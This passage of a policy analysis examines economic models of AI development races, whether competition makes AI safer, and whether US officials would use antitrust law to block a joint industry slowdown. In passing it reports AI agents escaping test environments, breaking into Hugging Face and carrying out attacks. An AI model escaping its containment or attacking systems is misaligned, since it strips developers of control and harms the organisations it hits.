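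The effect of adding developers also depends on how their risks add up. The table assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many developers there are. Gan's alternative assumption is that each developer adds its own fixed danger. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so a fourth developer would make the others do slightly less research. In Gan's calculations, total danger still rises with each added developer, up to five, because there are more places for a catastrophe to start. Similarly, in Loury's patent race, each company tries less hard as more companies join, but the industry as a whole moves faster.

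In the table, preventing a merger that would reduce three developers to two shortens the takeoff by about ten months, while preventing a common rule shortens it by 51 months. For an official who wants speed, enforcement against agreements therefore looks much more useful than merger control. But a rule that stretched an 18-month takeoff to almost six years would be very hard to sustain. If the developers could agree on a delay of at most a year, the takeoff would last 30 months with a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is not much slower or safer than two developers racing.

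### Mergers and restraint by one company

Gan's comparison of two and three developers is an imperfect guide to mergers. Every developer in the model has its own stock of chips, so going from three developers to two removes a third of the industry's computing power. In a real merger, the combined company would keep both companies' chips.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, avoid this problem by dividing a fixed pool of resources among any number of firms. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is better evidence than Gan's figures for the idea that blocking mergers speeds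 up AI, because here the merged firm slows down even though it has lost no resources.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good on average, but they all keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how a chief executive can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

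More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources also make AGI safer, because the firms can afford to work on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make it more dangerous. A government subsidy to each developer might therefore make the race faster and safer if there were two developers, but faster and riskier if there were ten.

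Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors will slow down too. That would weaken the hypothesis, because antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself. Gan is less hopeful. If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. Smaller cuts do no better in proportion to their size.

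The two models differ partly because a rival's response depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down, its rivals also slow slightly if the prize is large enough, but can speed up if it is small. Neither model shows how a real company's managers would react, and no frontier developer has yet slowed down for long enough for anyone to find out.

### When rivals can see each other

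In the models of AI development above, companies choose a pace once and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see how advanced the other is. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm is "pacing" when it advances no faster than safety knowledge does.

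In one example, a firm that slows to this pace gives up profit growth at a rate of 1 if its rival keeps racing, but only 0.5 if the rival slows too, because it no longer loses customers to the rival. On the same scale, the danger from racing is 0.9, so a firm benefits from slowing down together with its rival but not from slowing down alone. If the danger were below 0.5, the firms could not sustain a joint slowdown. If it were above 1, a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival always raced.

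At 0.9, then, the firms can end up racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. At least one developer's leader has described his position this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so."

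Two firms in this position can hold back without a contract, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. An enforcer would have trouble stopping such parallel conduct in court.

But pacing requires each firm to find out quickly what the other is doing. Developers have models internally before they release them, and the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. When firms could either race or pace, too long a delay in detecting a rival's progress can make pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could help by revealing progress before release. An official who wanted developers to keep racing might therefore achieve more by making them afraid to share information than by suing over a slowdown.

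In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the danger is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is, because a team that sees a close rival will drop precautions to stay ahead. But their teams act only once, so a reckless team does not have to worry about how the others will respond. Developers that release several models a year are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. If a developer thought it was a few weeks from a decisive lead, Armstrong's model would fit better, because its rivals might have no chance to respond.

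### Why a monopolist might hurry too

A developer without rivals would still want a better product. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop for good, so its results concern how far they go rather than how fast. If the firms can see each other stop, the technology always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

How much further rivals push the technology than a monopolist would depends on the market. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology cuts a firm's production costs. A monopolist would stop at a technology level of 0.51 and two rivals at 0.59, 15% further. In another, the more advanced firm takes a larger share of the market. With one set of values, their formulas give a stopping point of 1.9 for the monopolist and about 3.5 for the rivals, more than 80% further. These levels have no real-world unit,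 but the contrast suggests that rivalry matters most when customers strongly favor the more advanced firm.

The monopolist doesn't protect the public well either, because it stops when the danger to its own profits outweighs the benefit of going on, and ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Gan's common rule has the same defect, since it maximises what the developers are worth and leaves out everyone else's losses.

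Economists also disagree about whether competition always makes companies innovate faster. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason than a newcomer to improve a product, because the new version replaces its own old one. If a sole AI company earned $8 billion a year from its current model and could earn $10 billion from a better one, the improvement would be worth only $2 billion a year to it. A newcomer that could win half the market with the same model would gain $5 billion a year. Joseph Schumpeter, by contrast, had argued in 1942 that large companies with secure profits were often the best innovators, because they could afford research and expect to keep the rewards.

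Competition may speed up innovation in some markets and slow it in others. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared the patents of British companies with the amount of competition in their industries. They found an inverted U, in which innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that companies level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, and that tougher competition makes getting ahead more valuable. But tougher competition also reduces the profit that a company that has fallen behind can expect from catching up, which discourages it from innovating. The pattern may not be general, since Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American data.

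The leading AI developers are fairly close together, so more competition would probably make them go faster at present. That might change if there were many more of them, because frontier models are so expensive to train that a price war could leave developers unable to pay for the next one. So an official who wanted speed would have good reason to keep three or four well-funded developers separate, but much less reason to split them into ten.

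### The case that competition makes AI safer

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, contradicted the race models. Law360 reports that she sees competition in AI as mitigating risk, and that she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In a speech extract published by the European Commission, she described antitrust enforcement as Europe's first line of defence in keeping markets open, and said she had tried to stop big technology companies from extending their old dominance into AI.

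She was speaking at a conference in New York. A year earlier, at the same conference, Slater's *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition* had presented competition as the way to get ahead. An enforcer can hold both views. If competition produced better AI sooner and more safely, there would be little reason to object to a policy of protecting competition.

The best argument for Ribera's position is that a company whose coding agent deletes a client's files will lose business if the client can switch to a more reliable agent, whereas a monopolist's customers would have to put up with it. Rivals also have a motive to find and publicise faults in each other's models. If hospitals, banks and power companies use several different models, a flaw in one model will not disable every institution. Competition also makes it harder for a single company to control a technology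 that everyone depends on.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accept much of this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while at OpenAI. They describe the market, liability law and regulation as the usual reasons companies make safe products, and add that an unsafe product can damage a company's reputation. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if late entrants often win, developers have less reason to cut corners.

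But customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and Askell and colleagues think customers will struggle to judge complex AI systems. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers, who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Competition is therefore a better remedy for unreliable chatbots than for the dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

The drug industry shows that rivals can race without becoming careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that drug companies must test a product extensively before regulators let them sell it. Lawsuits, insurers and doctors who prefer proven medicines give them further reasons to test. A company can still hurry to patent a drug, but it can't get to market first by skipping the trials. AI developers face much weaker versions of these checks, so the comparison supports competition combined with regulation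 more than competition alone.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much competition on safety might achieve. If customers or regulators somehow made every developer raise its safety research from 5% of computing power to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. That is a large improvement, and about as much as cutting the number of developers from three to two. It would be larger still if the developers did not respond by putting more into capability research as well, 75% instead of 50%. (For the same reason, Gan doubts that the audits in the White House Accord would slow the race.)

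Antitrust could also affect how much a lead is worth, which may matter as much as the number of rivals. Gan considers an extreme case in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, so even competing developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some results private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

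Milder measures, such as making it easy for customers to take their data to another developer, have less certain effects. A temporary lead would be worth less if customers could leave as soon as a rival caught up, but more if they all moved at once to whichever model was best. Enforcers who follow Ribera and keep markets open could therefore weaken or intensify the race, depending on how customers behave.

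### Evidence from safety testing

If tougher competition makes developers less careful, it should also reduce the time they spend on safety tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Both explanations could be true, and a short automated test may find more than a long manual one, so the shorter testing time alone is not proof that OpenAI became less careful.

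OpenAI's safety policy from the same month is in some ways better evidence, because in it the company wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The policy follows the logic of the race models, in which caution is worth less to a company when others are not cautious. But it does not prove that OpenAI has lowered its standards.

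However, OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its agents had escaped from test environments, although it had strong rivals and no agreement with them. Rivalry evidently does not stop a developer from reacting to an accident that has already embarrassed it. It probably has more effect on precautions against accidents that have not happened yet, since these slow a company down and it may never learn whether it needed them.

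## Why officials might want AI development to stay fast

US officials most often cite rivalry with China as their reason for wanting AI to advance quickly. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium the same day because he thought China would catch up.

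The argument is stronger if the American lead is small. In June, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar" who still advises Trump, put the lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks of AI. If American developers took an extra year and Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the Americans could go from nine months ahead to three months behind. Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to copy, but officials who accept Sacks's estimate may not want to rely on that.

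However, the administration has not always put beating China first. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that in 2025 the administration let the chip maker Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But the chips also help those companies train AI. Amodei, whose company the administration saw as a drag on the American lead, wanted stricter export controls.

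The armed forces also want new models quickly. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said it must be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. The Pentagon also benefits from having several suppliers. In 2025, it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, so the Pentagon could turn to another developer if one fell behind or objected to a particular use. Having several suppliers would be little help if all four agreed to slow down.

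### Growth, share prices and lobbying

A slowdown could also hurt the economy, at least in the short run. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

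The sums have increased since then. *Antitrust and AI*, published by ITIF, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, puts planned spending for 2025 at $75 billion for Google and $100 billion for Amazon. By October 2026, according to Fortune, Google planned to spend up to $205 billion that year and Amazon about $220 billion. The companies expect income from better models to cover this spending, so a year's delay would postpone much of that income while they still had to pay for the buildings and chips. When the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, Reuters reported that one of investors' worries was that the Democrats' election victory would slow the construction of data centres.

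The government may gain a more direct financial interest in AI developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, Trump has raised the idea of the government owning part of AI companies. Ownership could give officials a reason to want slower development. A government with shares in two rival developers might earn more if both slowed down, because its position would be similar to that of a merged company's owners, who lose nothing when one half stops taking customers from the other.

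Investors have spent heavily to influence AI policy. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Chip makers also have an interest in fast development because developers that train larger models buy more chips.

A developer that is behind has a different reason to oppose a joint slowdown. If every company had to advance at the same pace, one that was six months behind would stay six months behind. But not every lagging company opposes a slowdown. Musk's company trails Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and he endorsed Amodei's essay within hours.

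This lobbying shows that officials often hear from people who profit from fast development. It is much weaker evidence that anyone asked them to bring antitrust cases, because companies that mention China in antitrust debates usually want less enforcement. ITIF, for example, argues that the AI industry is already highly competitive and that hasty action against investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI would endanger America's lead.

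### What antitrust officials count as harm

An antitrust official may oppose a slowdown for reasons unrelated to China, the armed forces or share prices. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* explains that US enforcers have for decades applied the consumer welfare standard, asking whether a merger or a company's conduct raised prices or reduced quality or innovation.

Suppose five developers that each release three models a year agree to release only one each. An official trained in this standard would count the ten lost models a year as harm to customers. The official's analysis would have no obvious place for a catastrophe that the agreement prevented, because most of the victims would not have been customers. The official's opposition to the agreement would not depend on competition with China.

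Many enforcers also believe that antitrust has made technology advance faster. In a speech at Georgetown University, Slater (2025) used the Justice Department's 1949 lawsuit against AT&T, the telephone monopoly, as an example. She said the settlement stopped the company from acting as a "central planner" of innovation in neighbouring industries. She also warned against tolerating monopolies in the name of national security, according to a law firm's summary of the speech (Mintz, 2025).

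In March 2026, David Lawrence, the policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said there was wide consensus that the United States had "probably waited too long" to act during Web 2.0, the period when social networks and other online platforms grew large. He wanted enforcers to watch for conduct that shuts out rivals and reduces the incentive to innovate (MLex, 2026).

These officials want faster innovation for the benefit of customers, and they expect open markets to produce it. Their beliefs could help keep developers racing even if nobody in the government had decided to use antitrust law for that purpose.

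### The AI Action Plan's order to the FTC

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. It ordered a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden and of the agency's final orders, injunctions and consent decrees (court-approved settlements of government cases). The agency was to seek to change or set aside any order, injunction or decree that unduly burdened AI innovation.

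In December 2025, the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That was a consumer protection case and did not involve competition among frontier developers.

The order is the clearest evidence that the White House will let its wish for faster AI development influence the FTC's decisions. But the order is meant to speed up development by dropping cases, whereas an official trying to stop a slowdown would have to bring or threaten a case. Some of the dropped cases might have made the industry more competitive. Axios (2025) reported that the plan could clash with the FTC's own work, and that the administration had just rescinded Biden's executive order on promoting competition.

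Two days after Lawrence's remarks, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, expressed a similar view. He said that concentration did not seem to be a problem in AI and that enforcers should be wary of intervening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He called it a blessing to have "at least five frontier AI labs" whose models overtook one another every week.

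Baasch evidently valued the race, but he thought it was going well without help from antitrust enforcers. A joint slowdown would end the overtaking he praised, and someone with his views might then want the agencies to act. But he spoke almost six months before Amodei asked for a waiver, and he did not discuss that possibility.

### Responses to the request for an exemption

At a Georgetown event on 15 September, Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made the administration's first public comments on Amodei's request. He did not name Anthropic. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, Godoy reports. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting the companies' sincerity.

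He did not say that a slowdown would help China or delay useful products, and he noted that Trump would set the federal government's AI policy. But whatever his reasons, his position would help keep developers racing.

In early October, the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360. Like Ferguson's accusation, this one is about barriers to newcomers rather than how soon more capable AI should arrive.

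Two Republican senators also rejected an exemption at a Senate hearing on 15 September, according to a Politico report reproduced in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly by warning that they were about to destroy the world. If they were about to do that, he said, "how about, stop". Josh Hawley said he would never agree to let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together".

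Cruz's advice is legally sound, since any company may decide on its own to stop, but it does not solve the collective action problem that led the companies to ask for help. Cruz also does not speak for every Republican, since Jim Banks had helped propose a narrow exemption in July.

In October 2025, before the request, Sacks made his main accusation against Anthropic, that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to make the rules serve its own interests. Sacks was objecting to Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and Axios reported that in November 2026 he made the same charge against Amodei's proposed legislation. He has argued both that rules would slow America down and that they would protect Anthropic from competition, and it is hard to tell which matters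 more to him.

An antitrust exemption is different from a liability exemption, which would protect AI companies from lawsuits over injuries or losses their systems caused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a liability exemption, but that does not suggest he wants developers to keep racing, because a company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be more careful. It is also not evidence of what he thinks about letting rivals discuss safety.

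### Whether officials simply distrust cartels

A simpler explanation for these objections is that officials dislike agreements among powerful competitors and would oppose a similar one in any industry. One test is whether the people who reject an exemption also reject other ways of slowing AI down. Someone who mainly wants speed should oppose any limit on the pace of development, whether Congress sets it or companies agree on it among themselves. People who mainly distrust cartels have less reason to oppose one set by Congress, though they might worry that the largest companies had shaped it.

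| | Objection to an exemption | Position on AI rules | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ferguson** | It would help to protect established companies | Suspicious of rules that those companies ask for | Distrust of cartels, though a wish for speed is possible |
| **Cruz** | The companies want a monopoly | Generally wants lighter regulation | Either |
| **Hawley** | The companies would collude | Wants stronger rules | Distrust of cartels |
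| **Hanley and Rao** | The request is a ruse | Want stronger rules | Distrust of corporate power |

Hawley is the clearest case. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on the day he rejected an exemption, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that two weeks later he called for new AI regulations at a hearing he chaired, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. He would not propose making developers liable for attacks by their AI agents if he wanted them to race regardless of the risk.

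Hanley and Rao, who criticise corporate power from outside the government, reach a similar conclusion. They reject an antitrust exemption but want structured safety talks. Their view and Hawley's show that a person can oppose a private slowdown and still want the government to restrain the companies.

Officials also objected to special treatment long before Amodei asked for a waiver. In April 2025, Slater said technology companies were arguing that they were too important in the AI race to face antitrust enforcement. According to PYMNTS, she said this was "almost like an argument for a de facto exemption" and rejected it. An official who cared only about speed might have agreed with the companies. Slater had left the Justice Department by April 2026, so her views may no longer carry much weight there.

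Her successor, however, also warned companies about working together. That month, five months before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant, but not with* (2026) quoted Assefi as saying that he wanted America to be a giant in AI, "but" also wanted to make sure that companies did not break the law by sharing information and collaborating. He seems to have seen antitrust enforcement as something to balance against American leadership in AI rather than a way to achieve it.

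Distrust of cartels therefore explains most of what antitrust officials have said. It does not explain the remarks by Trump and Johnson, who were talking about a slowdown in general and cited the race with China as their reason. It also only partly explains why some people oppose both an exemption and a legal limit. If Congress refused both, developers could not lawfully agree on a common pace, and no statute would impose one. An official who wanted that result could reach it using only ordinary arguments about monopoly.

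### Reasons for officials to want a slower pace

Some of the administration's decisions have made developers' work harder. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios said they effectively created a licensing system that could eventually affect other developers. The administration also proposed a system for vetting AI models, which made some in the industry wish for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a White House that opposes regulating AI but shapes the industry case by case, without clear rules.

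These measures suggest that officials don't want speed above everything else. But they mostly affect who may use a model and when, and a company waiting for a licence can continue to train its next model. Officials could want to control who gets powerful systems, yet still want American developers to build them as fast as possible and oppose a joint slowdown in training.

Cyberattacks are a strong reason for such control. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. Officials will get much of the blame if a hospital or power company goes down. However, attacks may not make them favour a slowdown, because they could also conclude that defenders need better AI quickly.

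Voters have given politicians another reason for caution. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states in November 2026, and voters sided with opponents in nearly all of them. Fewer data centres would eventually mean slower AI development. But many opponents worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, and a politician could try to satisfy them by making technology companies pay for their own power.

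Fear of losing control of AI is a more direct reason to slow down, and it has spread in Congress since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, senators pressed for more transparency and for developers to be held liable in the way makers of defective products are, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. But Trump has largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, Hallas (2026) reports in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*.

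Even so, Trump said in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, and on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with the companies. Congressional leaders did not follow it with a law. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that after AI executives visited the White House that day, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The president and his allies seem willing to accept safety measures as long as they do not limit the speed of development.

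### Whether officials have chosen antitrust as the means

There is strong public evidence that the White House and Republican leaders in Congress want AI development to stay fast. Trump, Johnson and Sacks have all said so, and the AI Action Plan made it policy. There is much weaker evidence that they have chosen antitrust to keep it fast. When they talk about the race with China, they are usually arguing against regulation or a moratorium. Ferguson, Cruz and Hawley did talk about antitrust, but they objected to monopoly and collusion.

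Slater came closest to linking the two subjects. In September 2025, Godoy reported that antitrust officials were watching for anticompetitive behaviour in AI as part of the administration's plan to cement American dominance. But Slater was mainly concerned about companies that cut their rivals off from essential supplies or customers, which is an ordinary reason to bring an antitrust case. In the same speech, she also gave a reason for competition that was unrelated to speed, arguing that it was the best protection against AI systems that all favoured the same political views.

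Officials who hope antitrust law will prevent a slowdown could get that result by doing nothing, so their silence is only weak evidence that they don't hope for it.

Officials' responses to requests that pose little threat to competition would be better evidence of their motives. If the Justice Department objected to Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other's unreleased models but approved a joint project to build larger ones, a wish for speed would explain its decisions much better than distrust of cartels.

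## Who decides which antitrust cases are brought

Before the government can bring an antitrust case against an AI developer, lawyers at the Justice Department or the FTC have to investigate, and their superiors have to approve the lawsuit. The hypothesis holds only if the president, or someone close to the president, can steer those decisions to keep developers racing. That was always possible at the Justice Department, and since 2025 it has become easier at both agencies.

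### From complaint to settlement

Many investigations begin with a complaint from a customer or a competitor, and others with a merger notice or a news report. The two agencies decide which of them will investigate, and that agency's staff make preliminary inquiries before asking permission to demand documents. Once the lawyers and economists have studied the evidence, they recommend suing or closing the investigation. The companies can usually argue their side to the agency's leaders before those leaders decide.

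| Stage | Who decides | How a president or adviser could intervene | Who outside the executive branch could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opening an investigation** | Staff, with their leaders' approval | Ask for one | Almost nobody |
| **Demanding documents** | The head of the Antitrust Division, or the FTC | Press them to demand more, or sooner | A judge, if the company resists |
| **Suing** | The head of the Antitrust Division, under the attorney general, or a majority of FTC commissioners | Overrule or dismiss officials who disagree | A judge, who can throw out a weak complaint |
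| **Trial** | A judge, sometimes with a jury | Change the government's arguments | The judge decides |
| **Settling** | The same leaders who approved the suit | Negotiate over the staff's heads | A judge, in Justice Department civil cases |
| **Dropping the case** | The same leaders | Order it | Usually nobody, if the defendant agrees |

Since Watergate, most administrations have had rules about which White House officials may discuss particular cases with the Justice Department. But these rules are only policy, so a president can change or ignore them.

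### The FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Presidents have always been able to fire the leaders of the Justice Department at will, but the law used to let them remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025, Trump fired both Democratic commissioners. One of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, challenged her dismissal. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only reason she was given was that her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

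On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that an agency uses that power when it sues companies or enforces regulations against them. It concluded that the president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who run the agency. The dissenting justices objected that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice.

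The ruling matters less to the hypothesis than it may seem, because a president who wanted to sue over a joint slowdown could already have used the Antitrust Division, which enforces the same law. But the FTC can no longer give an independent second opinion, because commissioners who said that a slowdown was harmless, or that an investigation of it was political, would now risk their jobs. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the agency as now as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department.

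In an executive order of February 2025, Trump had already told independent agencies, including the FTC, to consult the White House regularly about their priorities. He named the National Economic Council as one of the offices to consult. Its deputy director, Baasch, later praised the race among AI developers.

The Court left open whether a president may also directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency head has appointed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision may also affect civil service protections. If later rulings weaken those protections, the staff who write the recommendations will have more reason to worry about displeasing the White House.

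### Woodward, Candeub and the loss of experienced staff

The Antitrust Division has had three leaders since March 2025. The Senate confirmed Slater by 78 votes to 19, and she left in February 2026. Assefi then served as acting head until June. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, then took over direct oversight without formally announcing it or consulting the Senate.

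Woodward's objection to merely deferring to unelected officials is serious. Somebody has to choose which cases deserve public money, and voters cannot remove a career lawyer whose priorities they dislike. But the objection only justifies choosing among cases that the law supports, not suing over an agreement that the department's own economists think is harmless.

Trump chose Adam Candeub for the permanent job. Candeub was general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and telephone companies. *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Trump discussed the job with him at a meeting that included the White House counsel and Ferguson, the FTC's chairman.

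At Candeub's confirmation hearing on 5 August, several Democrats challenged his independence, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*. Senator Cory Booker said he would vote against Candeub because the division had become politicised, citing its decision to clear Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without conditions. Candeub repeatedly declined to discuss controversies at the FCC, citing attorney-client privilege, according to FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*. The consultancy thought his beliefs were clear enough and the main uncertainty was how much freedom he would have to act on them. It suggested watching whether he could choose his own deputies.

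Former leaders of the department and the division wrote a letter to the Senate, *Nomination of Adam Candeub as Assistant Attorney General, Antitrust Division* (2026), supporting him and urging prompt confirmation. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, disagreed in *Economic Liberties' Statement on Adam Candeub's Nomination Hearing* (2026). It expected him to serve big corporations because the FCC had approved every major merger it reviewed while he was its general counsel. Press coverage up to early December does not seem to report a Senate vote on him.

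Candeub has also argued that the size of the largest technology platforms threatens democratic debate, not only prices. Someone with that view could oppose a pact among leading AI developers without instruction from the White House, so it would be hard for an outsider to tell whether the official was acting on personal belief or following orders.

Both agencies have lost experienced people. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the division's chief said, months before he left, that applicants no longer needed the substantial record it used to require. He presented this as good news for young lawyers. Having less experienced staff probably makes the division worse at winning a complicated trial against companies that can afford the best lawyers in the country. It limits investigations much less, since a fairly junior lawyer can draft a demand for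 documents.

### The HPE–Juniper settlement

A merger case from 2025 shows in unusual detail how political appointees can overrule antitrust staff. In January 2024, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networks to large organisations. Cisco led that market, HPE was second and Juniper third, and together they had more than 70% of it. Juniper had grown quickly with the help of AI tools, and HPE had responded with a programme called "Beat Mist", after Juniper's product. The Justice Department investigated the merger for a year and sued in January 2025, days after Trump took office.

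Most of what happened next is public because a group of states later obtained documents and sworn testimony. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) summarises the states' account, which the department and HPE did not meaningfully contest.

HPE hired three well-connected advisers. One, William Levi, had helped pick candidates for senior posts in the department after the 2024 election, probably including several of the officials he then lobbied. Another, Mike Davis, was a friend of Slater's who had posted "3 into 2? You must sue." when the department sued. The third, Arthur Schwartz, concentrated on the CIA and the Pentagon.

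HPE offered to license some of Juniper's AI software to a competitor. It also offered an "Invest in America" plan to spend more than $70 billion over five years, which had nothing to do with wireless networks. The plan resembles O'Keefe's example of a government using a butter merger to get cheaper guns. The division's officials refused to settle unless the merged company sold a large wireless business. Slater objected to including the investment plan, and in June she rejected HPE's argument that building a national champion would help national security.

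Roger Alford, one of Slater's deputies, testified that she had told him of a private call in which Davis threatened to "destroy" her job if she did not approve the settlement. His account of the call is second-hand. After a meeting on 5 June, Alford shook hands with everyone present and told each of them, "No more lobbyists. I'm serious."

HPE then went to officials above the division. On 18 June, its chief legal officer and Levi met Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, and discussed national security as well as the lawsuit. Around this time, the CIA's director and other intelligence officials expressed support for HPE. Around 25 June, Mizelle told HPE that Woodward would take over the negotiations, and two days later HPE and the department reached a deal. HPE would license the software and sell Instant On, a business that was aimed mainly at smaller customers and had about 0.1%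 of the market in question.

In July, the department fired Alford and his colleague William Rinner. It cited "insubordination", but Alford testified that he had learned the firings were punishment for objecting to the settlement. Eight weeks earlier, Rinner had promised in a speech that the division would "not leverage the threat of law enforcement" to achieve policy goals clearly beyond the law. According to the court, Slater resigned the following February, but FGS Global says the administration removed her after she resisted a settlement it wanted.

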